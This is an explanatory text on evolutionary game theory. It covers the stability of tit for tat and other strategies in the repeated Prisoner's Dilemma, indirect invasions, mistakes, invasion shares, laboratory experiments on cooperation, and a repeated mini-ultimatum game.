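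The three strategies above show why the difference matters. At δ = 0.9, suspicious tit for tat earns an expected 26.3 points against tit for tat, while tit for tat earns 30 against itself. Suspicious tit for tat therefore dies out while tit for tat is common, and tit for two tats loses its advantage. After a small invasion, the population contains slightly more tit for two tats than before, and the two cooperative strategies tie again. Lasting damage would require suspicious tit for tat to keep reappearing, or tit for two tats to become common for some other reason.

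However, neutral stability is a weak basis for predicting cooperation. Kuhn reports that strategies with any level of cooperation from 0% to 100% can meet Bendor and Swistak's condition.

Strict stability can also return if the model allows fewer strategies. If tit for tat and constant defection are the only two, no mutant ties with tit for tat, and it is an ESS whenever δ exceeds (T−R)/(T−P). *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) studies a version of the game in which strategies are sequences of moves. In one example, only one sequence is stable at first, but raising the discount factor makes a second one stable, in which two defections are followed by cooperation. This sequence is stable only if deviating from it leaves a player strictly worse off, which requires players to give enough weight to the cooperation at the end.

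### Indirect invasion

In a finite population, a neutral mutant can become common by chance alone, a process biologists call drift. If it becomes common enough, a second mutant may profit from its presence and invade, which is called an indirect invasion.

Unconditional cooperators can open such a path out of a tit-for-tat population. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rare constant defector averages 5 − 4δ per round against tit for tat and 5 against an unconditional cooperator. If a share x of the population plays tit for tat and everyone else cooperates unconditionally, the defector averages 5 − 4δx, while the residents average 3. Defectors therefore spread if x is below 1/(2δ). At δ = 0.9, this happens when unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population.

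But defectors who start to spread do not always take over. As they exploit unconditional cooperators, these become rarer, and the defectors increasingly meet tit-for-tat players, who let them exploit only the first round. Under the replicator dynamics, the dividing line between takeover and recovery is

(3δ−1)x − (1−δ)y = 1−δ,

where x and y are the shares of tit for tat and unconditional cooperation. Before any defectors arrive, x + y = 1, and the line gives x = (1−δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, tit for tat therefore needs a share of about 11%. With less, defectors take over. With a share between 11% and 56%, they spread for a while and then die out, leaving a larger share of tit-for-tat players than before.

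A population of constant defectors can move toward cooperation if drift first makes suspicious tit for tat common enough. A mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can then invade. Suspicious tit for tat copies the mutant's first move, so both cooperate from round two on. The mutant averages 3δ per round against suspicious tit for tat and δ² against constant defectors, while the residents earn 1. The mutant spreads if the share of suspicious tit for tat is above (1−δ²)/(3δ−δ²).

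García and van Veelen illustrate both paths at δ = 3/4. The table gives the shares that drift must produce at three game lengths.

| δ | Expected rounds | Unconditional cooperators needed for defectors to spread | Unconditional cooperators needed for defectors to take over | Suspicious tit for tat needed for cooperation to invade defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 33% | 67% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44% | 89% | 10% |
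| 0.99 | 100 | 49% | 99% | 1% |

In these examples, lengthening the game makes tit for tat harder to overturn and constant defection easier to overturn. Neither becomes safe, because a neutral mutant can drift to any share of the population. A single neutral mutant in a population of N players has a 1 in N chance of eventually replacing everyone else if no other mutants appear.

*Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) proposes a stricter test. A neutrally stable strategy passes if none of the mutants that tie with it can give another mutant an advantage. No strategy in a long enough repeated Prisoner's Dilemma passes. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that if δ is large enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and create an advantage for a second mutant. The proof covers any stage game with a conflict between individual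 and collective interests. It also covers populations that mix several strategies, which Boyd and Lorberbaum's result for pure strategies does not.

*In and out of equilibrium* (2010), an earlier version of the work, adds that the paths generally lead both to more cooperation and to less. It argues that populations should still be fairly cooperative and somewhat reciprocal on average, because of how indirect invasions work. The shares in the table fit that expectation, but they describe only two of very many paths.

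### What happens in simulated populations

Even if there is a path out of every equilibrium, it may be too rare for evolution to find. García and van Veelen addressed this in 2018 with simulations in which strategies could grow without limit in complexity. Each strategy was a finite-state automaton, a simple machine whose current state determines its move and, together with the partner's move, its next state. Constant defection needs one state and tit for tat needs two.

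All players began as constant defectors. In each generation, they met in random pairs and played a game of random length. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and each offspring had a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move in a state, or change which state came next. In a population of 512, a new mutant appeared about once every 20 generations.

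The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each. Tit for tat's minimum δ is therefore 1/3, which gives an average of 1.5 rounds. With δ at 0.75, the games averaged four rounds, but the populations still kept moving between cooperation and defection.

To find out why, García and van Veelen recorded which strategies made up at least 90% of the population and checked whether each common strategy was a best reply to itself. Large populations spent almost all of their time at Nash equilibria. In their 2016 work, they used the same method and attributed more than 80% of departures from equilibrium to indirect invasions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. These percentages depend partly on the 90% cut-off. A much higher cut-off would count mutants that soon died out as departures,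 while a much lower one would hide mixtures of strategies.

García and van Veelen concluded that more sophisticated strategies would not end the cycles, since the theorem covers strategies of any sophistication. They expect the amount of cooperation to depend more on which mutants tend to arise. In their simulations, every new automaton is a modified copy of an existing one, so the current resident strategies influence which invasion is likely next.

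### What complexity costs change

The argument so far assumes that complexity doesn't reduce a strategy's payoff. If each internal state reduces it slightly, tit for tat does slightly worse than unconditional cooperation, which needs one state fewer. Unconditional cooperators then spread among tit-for-tat players by selection instead of drift. Among constant defectors, the penalty favors the residents, because suspicious tit for tat needs two states and so gets a slightly lower payoff than they do.

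*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) studies players who prefer the simpler of two machines only when both earn the same. Under that assumption, the one-state machine that always defects is the only ESS.

Complexity costs do not necessarily eliminate cooperation. Van Veelen and García (2019) found in *In and out of equilibrium II* that with small positive costs, constant defection has a uniform invasion barrier, a single share of the population that any mutant must exceed before it can spread. None of the more cooperative equilibria is robust against indirect invasion. But average cooperation could still lie anywhere between zero and its level without these costs, depending on the size of the costs and the population. If costs are tiny, drift in a small population can carry a slightly disadvantaged mutant over the barrier.

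### How mistakes can restore strict stability

Without mistakes, two strategies can tie because many situations never arise. If players sometimes make the wrong move, every sequence of moves has some chance of occurring, and strategies that respond differently to any sequence earn different payoffs. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every sequence of moves. Constant defection has this property, and so does a modified version of tit for tat.

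Ordinary tit for tat is not strictly stable at any δ. Retaliating against a mistake does at least as well as forgiving it only if δ is at most (T−R)/(R−S), but tit for tat resists an alternating mutant only if δ is at least that value. At exactly that value, retaliating only ties with forgiving, so tit for tat does no better than a forgiving mutant. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it also fails there because, after both players have defected, either would gain by cooperating once.

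Rare mistakes make tit for tat less secure in a long game, because an unconditional cooperator then has an advantage among tit-for-tat players and no longer needs drift to spread.

FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* describes how the economist Robert Sugden repaired tit for tat by adding the idea of good standing. Players begin in good standing and lose it if they defect when the rule tells them to cooperate. They regain it by cooperating for one round, during which a partner in good standing may defect against them without losing standing. A player who defects by mistake therefore receives S for one round, and then both players return to cooperation.

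The rule passes Boyd's test if two conditions hold. An unprovoked defection must lower the player's expected payoff, which requires δ > (T−R)/(R−S). A player who has lost standing must also do better by earning S once and then R than by defecting again for P, which requires δ > (P−S)/(R−S). Punishing a partner in bad standing is always better than cooperating, since it earns T instead of R and does not delay the return to cooperation.

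The same kind of check gives thresholds for other strategies. The version of grim trigger in the table defects forever once either player, including its own user, has defected.

| Strategy | Strict best reply after every sequence if | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | always | every δ | every δ |
| Grim trigger | δ > (T−R)/(T−P) | above 0.50 | above 0.33 |
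| Tit for tat with standing | δ > the larger of (T−R)/(R−S) and (P−S)/(R−S) | above 0.67 | above 0.33 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | δ > (T−R)/(R−P) | never | above 0.50 |
| Tit for tat | never | never | never |

If mistakes are rare enough, the values in the table are the minimums for full evolutionary stability. In the two example games, they equal the thresholds for neutral stability without mistakes. Sugden's version of tit for tat gains strict stability without needing a longer game than the original. But constant defection is strictly stable at every length, so even with mistakes a population may remain at either cooperation or defection.

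Whether mistakes help also depends on whether partners move at the same time or take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* compares the two cases for strategies that respond to both players' last moves. With simultaneous moves, win-stay lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if mistakes are rare and the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost. When partners take turns, every stable cooperative strategy has to randomise after both have defected, and none is an ESS. Less cooperation often evolves in that game, though the difference is smaller than the stability results suggest.

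### Mistakes in larger groups

*Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) studies groups of n players. Each contribution costs the contributor c and creates a benefit b, which the whole group shares equally. Conditional cooperators contribute in the first round and continue as long as enough of the others contributed in the previous round. The strictest stop after a single defection.

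Without mistakes, only the strictest rule resists constant defectors, and it does so if

δ > (c − b/n)/(b − b/n).

With b = 2 and c = 1, the minimum discount factor is 0.33 in a group of four and 0.44 in a group of ten, and it approaches c/b, or 0.5, as the group grows. Above the minimum, the strictest rule is only neutrally stable, because more tolerant cooperators behave identically when nobody defects. If these cooperators spread by drift, defectors can invade, just as they can when unconditional cooperators spread among tit-for-tat players.

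Choi and Huhh then let conditional cooperators fail to contribute by mistake, and found that every conditional rule, strict or tolerant, can become evolutionarily stable if δ is high enough. With mistakes, the strictest rule no longer behaves identically to more tolerant ones. Mistakes also help tolerant rules against defectors. A defector uses up some of the group's tolerance, so it takes fewer mistakes before the others stop contributing and leave the defector nothing to exploit.

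The contrast with tit for tat comes from group size. In a pair, a player who forgives a mistake restores cooperation immediately. In a group of four or more where everyone else follows the strictest rule, a lone forgiver can't restore it, because the others still see too many defections. The forgiver contributes c, gets back only b/n, and does worse than a player who stops contributing. This makes the strictest rule more secure, but it also lets a single mistake end cooperation for the whole group. If each of ten contributors has a 1% chance of making a mistake in a round, about one round in ten contains at least one mistake.

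### Strategies that learn about their partners

A player could also try to infer its partner's strategy. *Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced Bayesian tit for tat, which starts by assuming that its partner is equally likely to use any reactive strategy. After every round it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. It then adopts the most likely strategy and cooperates with the corresponding probability. A version that cooperated less than the inferred probability did better than a larger set of reactive strategies. A more generous version did better when the ratio of benefit to cost was high.

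Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, tested the strategy in a game where the benefit of cooperating was 10 times its cost in a rich environment and twice its cost in a poor one. Any defection in the rich environment moved the pair to the poor one, and they compared three rules for returning. Under the strictest rule, which required both players to cooperate, Bayesian tit for tat resisted constant defection and outcompeted 10 of the 16 reactive strategies that never randomise. Under the other two rules it outcompeted eight or nine.

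The Bayesian strategy could not keep out unconditional cooperators under the strictest rule. Two Bayesian players sometimes defect against each other and so earn less than two players who always cooperate. Patra and colleagues warn that constant defectors could follow, since they can invade unconditional cooperators. This resembles the indirect invasion of tit for tat, except that here the first mutant has an advantage. The Bayesian strategy raised cooperation in their evolutionary simulations, but the simulations could not test this path because they excluded strategies that played tit for tat or always cooperated in the rich environment.

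Patra and colleagues set δ at 0.9 because Bayesian tit for tat needs many rounds to learn. Even then, only about 0.6% of games reach round 50, so the player seldom gathers much evidence about its partner. A higher δ would allow more learning. The results cover only one value of δ, so they don't establish a critical discount factor to compare with those of simpler strategies.

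## How many reciprocators are needed to start, and do people respond to the thresholds?

Tit for tat's stability threshold applies to a population that already reciprocates. It does not explain how reciprocity begins. A rare tit-for-tat player among constant defectors cooperates once with each partner, gets nothing back, and so earns less than they do at any game length. Drift can move a population away from constant defection. Tit for tat can also spread directly if enough players use it from the start, and the share required falls quickly as the game gets longer. This share also helps predict how people play in laboratory experiments, where the stability threshold alone predicts poorly.

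### The share at which tit for tat spreads

Suppose a share x of a large population plays tit for tat in the donation game and everyone else always defects. In the first round, a tit-for-tat player loses c whoever the partner is, and a defector loses nothing. Either type receives b if its partner plays tit for tat, so a tit-for-tat player ends the first round c behind a defector.

In the later rounds, two tit-for-tat players gain b − c each per round, while every pair that includes a defector earns nothing. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1−δ), and a tit-for-tat player has a like-minded partner with probability x. Tit for tat therefore earns more than constant defection if

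x(b−c)δ/(1−δ) > c, or x > (1−δ)c/(δ(b−c)).

The value on the right is the invasion share. Tit for tat spreads until everyone uses it if its initial share is above this value, and dies out if its share is below. With b = 3 and c = 1, the invasion share is 1 at δ = 1/3, one half at δ = 1/2, one third at δ = 0.6 and about 6% at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.9, a pair plays nine more rounds on average after the first, so a tit-for-tat player earns 18 points in those rounds with each partner who reciprocates. One reciprocating partner in 18 is therefore enough to offset the point the player loses by cooperating with every partner in the first round.

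In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, the first-round loss depends on the partner. It is T−R against a cooperator and P−S against a defector. The invasion share becomes

(P−S) / [(R−P)δ/(1−δ) − (T−R) + (P−S)].

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the share of reciprocators needed to start falls from 100% at δ = 1/2 to one third at δ = 2/3 and about 6% at δ = 0.9.

### Three thresholds from one formula

Setting the invasion share to 1, 1/2 or 1/3 and solving for δ gives three minimum values, each higher than the one before. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, derives all three thresholds from the payoffs of tit for tat and constant defection.

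| Invasion share | Minimum δ in the donation game | b = 3, c = 1 | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stability) | c/b | 0.33 (1.5 rounds) | 0.50 (2 rounds) |
| 1/2 (risk dominance) | 2c/(b+c) | 0.50 (2 rounds) | 0.60 (2.5 rounds) |
| 1/3 (one-third rule) | 3c/(b+2c) | 0.60 (2.5 rounds) | 0.67 (3 rounds) |

Being above the stability threshold guarantees only that a population of tit-for-tat players keeps out rare constant defectors. Just above the threshold, tit for tat spreads only if almost the whole population already plays it, so a modest number of defectors would be enough to overturn it.

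Tit for tat is risk-dominant if it does better than constant defection when the two are equally common. If the starting shares were picked at random, it would then be more likely than not to take over. The idea comes from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who used it to choose between equilibria. The risk-dominant strategy also has the higher expected payoff for a player who has no idea what the partner will do and so treats both strategies as equally likely.

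For any Prisoner's Dilemma, the risk-dominance threshold is (T−R+P−S)/(T−S). In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived a stricter critical discount factor of this kind from a set of axioms and proposed it to replace the standard one, (T−R)/(T−P). The standard value leaves out S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. This payoff matters only when a player is unsure whether the partner will reciprocate, and then it matters a great deal.

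### A single reciprocator in a finite population

The one-third rule concerns a takeover that starts from a single player. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, modelled a population of fixed size N. At each step one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member. A neutral mutant has a 1 in N chance of taking over. Selection favours tit for tat replacing defection if a single tit-for-tat mutant among defectors has a higher chance than this, even though tit for tat is at a disadvantage while it is rare.

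When payoffs have only a small effect on fitness and the population is large, this happens if the invasion share is below one third. A tit for tat mutant's chance of taking over depends on the strategy's advantage or disadvantage at every share between 0 and 1, but low shares count for more. In the formula for the takeover probability, the payoff difference when i individuals play tit for tat has weight N−i, the number of defectors left. The average share under these weights is one third. Since tit for tat's advantage grows linearly with its share, the weighted total is positive exactly when tit for tat earns more than defection at a share of one third.

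Cooperation needs longer games to start in small populations, because a player who helps a partner is also helping one of its few competitors. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimum is 10.5 rounds in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four and about 3.9 in a population of ten, and it approaches three rounds as the population grows. Very large populations are also unfavourable, because if the strength of selection stays the same as the population grows, the mutant's early disadvantage becomes almost impossible to overcome by luck. Nowak and colleagues found that populations of intermediate size are best for starting cooperation.

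A takeover can be unlikely even when selection favours it. Suppose a population of 100 plays ten-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each point adds 0.1% to fitness. The formula then gives a single tit-for-tat player about a 1.2% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. The difference matters over many generations because the mutation can arise repeatedly.

Nowak and colleagues call a strategy evolutionarily stable in a finite population only if selection opposes both a mutant's initial spread and its eventual takeover. In a large population, constant defection always meets the first condition against tit for tat, but it fails the second once the game is long enough to satisfy the one-third rule.

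### Clusters

All these calculations assume that players meet at random. Axelrod and Hamilton showed that tit for tat can start from a much smaller base if its users meet one another more often than chance would have it. In their calculation, a small group of tit-for-tat players has a share p of its meetings within the group. The group is so small that the surrounding defectors almost never meet its members, so the defectors earn P in every round. The group does better than they do if

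pR/(1−δ) + (1−p)(S + δP/(1−δ)) > P/(1−δ).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player expects 30 points against another tit-for-tat player and 9 against a defector, while defectors expect 10 against each other. If tit-for-tat players have a share p of their meetings with each other, they do better than the defectors when 30p + 9(1−p) > 10, which requires p to be above about 5%. At δ = 2/3, the three totals are 9, 2 and 3, and p must be above about 14%.

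| δ | Expected rounds | Invasion share, b = 3, c = 1 | Invasion share, payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Meetings within a cluster needed, either game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 25% | 33% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% | 5.9% | 4.8% |

In long games, the percentages needed under random meetings and in clusters are almost the same, but the first is a share of the population and the second is a share of the cluster members' meetings. At δ = 0.9, about 6% of the whole population must play tit for tat if meetings are random. A cluster could consist of ten players in a population of 10,000, provided that one in 20 of their meetings is with another member. Clusters have a further advantage in short games, because defectors outside the cluster have almost no chance to exploit its members and so miss the extra income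 they would get under random meetings.

Neighbours and relatives are the obvious candidates for such groups. In a one-round donation game, the cluster condition becomes p > c/b. Nowak obtains the same inequality for help among relatives, where p is the share of interactions between relatives who use the same strategy. Repetition lowers the required p because a cooperator gains in every round with another cooperator but loses only once to a defector.

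Once tit for tat is established in long enough games, defectors can't invade by arriving in clusters. When mutual cooperation gives a higher average payoff than taking turns at exploitation, no strategy averages more than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, against its own kind. If δ is high enough for tit for tat to resist alternation as well as constant defection (at least 2/3 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0), no strategy averages more than R per round against tit for tat either. A cluster therefore can't do better than the residents, however often its members meet each other. Axelrod and Hamilton compared this effect to a ratchet. Cooperation can still break down if unconditional cooperators spread by drift, because defectors can then invade.

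### From population shares to beliefs

The invasion share also applies to people who choose their own strategies. A player deciding between reciprocity and constant defection should reciprocate only if the chance of meeting another reciprocator is above the invasion share. The threshold is the same for tit for tat and grim trigger, because reciprocators of either kind always cooperate with each other and cooperate only once with a constant defector.

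Dal Bó and Fréchette tested how people behave on either side of these values in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). Each of the 266 students at New York University played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a partner chosen at random for each game. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game continued. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 throughout, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was 1/2 or 3/4. Each student faced one of the six combinations. The last two columns give the percentage who cooperated in the first round.

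| δ | R | Stability threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Invasion share | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | none | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

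In their first game, the students showed little response to either threshold. With R at 40, they cooperated less when δ was higher. The treatments diverged with experience, and five of the six moved in the direction that the invasion share predicts. Cooperation fell where the initial share of cooperators was below the invasion share, and usually rose where it was above. The exception was the treatment with δ at 1/2 and R at 48, in which 57% of students cooperated at first, well above the required 38%, but cooperation averaged only 39% over all games. Some of those early cooperators may not have been reciprocators, which can't be determined from a single opening move.

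The gap grew as the sessions went on. In games that began after at least 110 rounds of play, when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 5.5% of students cooperated in the first round. When it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, 22% did, down from 31% at the start. When it was both, 71% did, up from 47%. But cooperation was lower in the last game than in the first in three of the nine risk-dominant sessions. Only the treatment with the highest δ and the highest reward reached high cooperation in every session.

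The students seem to have learned partly from the partners they happened to meet. In all six treatments, those whose last partner had opened with cooperation were more likely to cooperate with the next one. This fits people revising their estimate of the number of reciprocators. It also means that two groups with the same payoffs and the same δ can end up with very different levels of cooperation if their early estimates lie near the invasion share.

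### Is there a jump, and at which threshold?

In Dal Bó's comparison of random and fixed game lengths, players also cooperated more in the random games when the mean length was only two rounds. In the first round, 31% of players cooperated, against 13% in a fixed game of two rounds. Across all rounds, cooperation rose from 9% in one-shot games to 27% in random games with δ = 1/2 and about 38% in those with δ = 3/4.

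The same experiment contains a cleaner test of the stability threshold. Dal Bó used two payoff tables, both with T = 100 and S = 10. The first had R = 65 and P = 35, for a stability threshold of 0.54, and the second had R = 75 and P = 45, for a threshold of 0.45. At δ = 1/2, which lies between these thresholds, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first table and 19% under the second. The risk-dominance threshold is 2/3 for both tables, so it can't explain the difference. The second table didn't encourage cooperation in general either, since one-shot games produced slightly less mutual cooperation under it than under the first.

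Being above the stability threshold therefore makes a difference, but 19% is still a low rate. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. By the seventh repeated game, 14% of players opened with cooperation where it could not be an equilibrium and 49% where it could. When the treatments are divided by risk dominance instead, the figures are 16% where cooperation was not risk dominant and 56% where it was.

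These averages, which make the two thresholds look about equally good, don't show what happens between them. Where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, Dal Bó and Fréchette found cooperation rates similar to those in one-shot games. For the fifteenth game, they estimated that cooperation jumped by about 12 percentage points at the risk-dominance threshold, then rose by roughly 17 points for each further 0.1 of δ. Below that threshold, raising δ had no clear effect. They found no statistically reliable jump at the stability threshold.

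A comparison within the experiment of Blonski and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Two of their treatments had δ = 0.875. With payoffs scaled so that R is 1 and P is 0, the first had T = 3 and S = −2, and the second had T = 1.5 and S = −3.5. The stability threshold is 0.67 for the first treatment and 0.33 for the second, but the risk-dominance threshold is 0.8 for both. Cooperation rates in the seventh repeated game were similar, at 30% and 35%. Players in the second treatment had much less to gain from defecting but much more to lose from trusting the wrong partner, and these differences seem to have roughly cancelled out. With only 20 participants in each treatment, this evidence is suggestive at best.

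It also shows the limits of risk dominance, because δ was above the threshold in both treatments and most players still defected. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where the invasion share was small or δ was far above the risk-dominance threshold. They could not tell which measure predicts behaviour better, because the two are almost perfectly correlated across the payoffs that past experimenters chose. Whichever is better, there is no particular reason to assume, as the risk-dominance threshold does, that players expect half of their partners to reciprocate. Many people seem to expect fewer, or to want a margin of safety.

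These results depend on players' experience. In the first experiments with random endings, run in 1978, participants played a single game at each δ, and raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. From the later data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that the same change, with the same payoffs, would increase cooperation by 13 points in a player's first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. Players also respond to chance differences in game length. They were six points more likely to cooperate with the next partner after a game of 15 rounds than after a game of five, although the length of one game does not predict the length of the next.

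Uncertainty about the partner is the usual explanation for the stricter threshold, but *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) offers another. It shows that above this threshold there is an equilibrium that survives small changes in payoffs and imperfect observation of the partner's moves. In this equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise when only one of them has cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette doubt that most people play this way. In their data, five strategies that never randomise, including constant defection, grim trigger and tit for tat, exactly match 84% of the play in games of more than one round, once players have had some practice. Win-stay lose-shift, which does well in simulations with mistakes, is rare among people.

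The explanation based on uncertainty also implies that the threshold should change if players can learn more about each other. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a separate critical discount factor for players who can talk before choosing their strategies.

### When the partner's strategy is known

If people fail to respond sharply to the stability threshold only because they are uncertain about the other player's strategy, removing that uncertainty should make them switch cleanly from defection to cooperation at the threshold. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested this by having people play against a computer and telling them it used grim trigger. With payoffs of T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, the best plan was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and to defect in every round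 if it was below. The risk-dominance threshold of 0.57 did not affect the best choice, because the computer always reciprocated.

Cooperation rose gradually but substantially as δ increased. In the first group of students, 10% cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.1 and 76% at δ = 0.7. Among online workers, the figures were 26% and 74%. A second group of students, who faced longer games, went from 15% at δ = 0.1 to 78% at δ = 0.85. Duffy and colleagues note that the response to δ was much stronger than in experiments between people, especially in the first group of students, so uncertainty about the partner seems to weaken that response. Yet about a quarter of players defected in games where cooperation was clearly better, and only 1% to 3% followed the best plan throughout.

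Between 40% and 54% of players cooperated at least once after they had defected, even though the computer was then certain to defect for the rest of the game. This mistake became less common with practice. Many others began by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, and this became more common with practice. Such guesses are worthless when δ is constant. Players who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning made fewer mistakes of cooperating after defecting and earned more, but they seemed, if anything, more inclined to defect when they guessed the game was about to end.

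Players' attempts to guess the last round make earlier experiments harder to interpret. When one of two cooperating players suddenly defects, researchers may attribute it to a slip or to an expectation that the partner would defect. Duffy and colleagues found the same behaviour against a partner that could neither slip nor suddenly defect, which suggests that some players treat a random ending as if it were a deadline.

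## Why can a longer game destroy a fair arrangement?

A longer game can destroy a fair arrangement when unfairness brings a loss at first and a gain later. Mandal and colleagues found such a case in a repeated sharing game. An offerer who makes only low offers gets nothing in the first round, because its partner refuses, but the partner then gives in and the offerer takes nearly everything from the second round on. With the shares they used, the offerer does better by being unfair once the game lasts more than about 2.1 rounds on average. A defector facing tit for tat gains first and loses later, so reciprocity needs a game of some minimum length. If the partner in the sharing game never gives in, the offerer's later gains disappear, and fairness withstands such offerers however long the game lasts.

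### Offers and demands in a single round

In the ultimatum game, an offerer proposes how to divide a resource such as food or money, and an accepter agrees or refuses. If the accepter refuses, both get nothing. An accepter who cares only about its own share should take any amount above zero, so an offerer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

Mandal and colleagues use the mini-ultimatum game because a rule for responding to every possible offer would need infinitely many parameters. The offerer offers either a high share h or a low share l. At the same time, the accepter demands h or l as the least it will accept. The high share is 0.5, an equal split. The low share can be any smaller amount, and they set it at 0.05 in their simulations.

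| Offer, demand | Offerer gets | Accepter gets |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 1 − h = 0.5 | h = 0.5 |
| High, low | 1 − h = 0.5 | h = 0.5 |
| Low, high | 0 | 0 |
| Low, low | 1 − l = 0.95 | l = 0.05 |

Fairness is fragile in a game of one round. When every offerer offers half, accepters who demand little earn exactly as much as those who demand half, so they can become common by chance. An offerer who offers 0.05 earns 0.95 from each accepter who demands little and nothing from the rest. If more than 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%, of accepters demand little, offering 0.05 earns more on average than the certain 0.5 from offering half.

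When offers and demands are both low, by contrast, an offerer who alone switched to high offers would lose 0.45 a round, and an accepter who alone switched to high demands would lose 0.05. In a single round, therefore, only the unfair outcome of the two is evolutionarily stable.

### Payoffs over the whole game

In the repeated game, each player keeps the same role and the same partner throughout. A fair player goes high in every round, and an unfair player goes low in every round. A complier starts high and then copies the partner's last move. (The model also has an "anti-complier", which starts high and then does the opposite of the partner's last move, but it plays no part in the critical value.)

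The table gives average payoffs per round for h = 0.5 and l = 0.05, with the offerer's payoff first.

| | Fair accepter | Complier accepter | Unfair accepter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair offerer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Complier offerer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.45δ, 0.5 − 0.45δ |
| Unfair offerer | 0, 0 | 0.95δ, 0.05δ | 0.95, 0.05 |

Only two of the nine pairings depend on δ, because they are the only ones in which behaviour changes after the first round. When a complier offerer meets an unfair accepter, the first offer is high and each gets 0.5. The offerer then copies the accepter's low demand, and the accepter gets 0.05 in every later round. When an unfair offerer meets a complier accepter, the accepter's first demand is high, so neither gets anything. The accepter then lowers its demand to match the low offer, so the offerer gets 0.95 and the accepter 0.05 in every later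 round. The first round has weight 1 − δ in the average and the later rounds together have weight δ, which gives the entries in the table.

Compliers in both roles follow the tit-for-tat rule of copying the partner's last move. An offerer who copies a low demand cuts the partner's income, but an accepter who copies a low offer agrees to it, which rewards the partner for making it.

### What stability means with two roles

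Offerers meet only accepters, so the model has two large populations, and strategies compete only within each role. An unfair offerer spreads if it earns more than other offerers, whether or not the accepters suffer. *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty, 2024) gives owner and intruder, and host and parasite, as other examples of such roles.

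Suppose mutants make up a small share εₒ of offerers and a small share εₐ of accepters. Let mₒ be the resident offerers' margin, meaning the amount by which they earn more than mutant offerers at these shares, and let mₐ be the resident accepters' margin. Mandal and colleagues use a condition from the mathematician Ross Cressman. The resident pair is stable if, for all small enough shares that are not both zero,

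εₒmₒ > 0 or εₐmₐ > 0.

Despite the "or", a strong margin in one role can't make up for a negative margin in the other, because the condition must also hold when mutants appear in one role alone. If only offerers mutate, εₐ is 0 and the second inequality becomes 0 > 0, which is false, so the resident offerers must have a positive margin of their own. The same reasoning applies to accepters. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, where they review the competing definitions.

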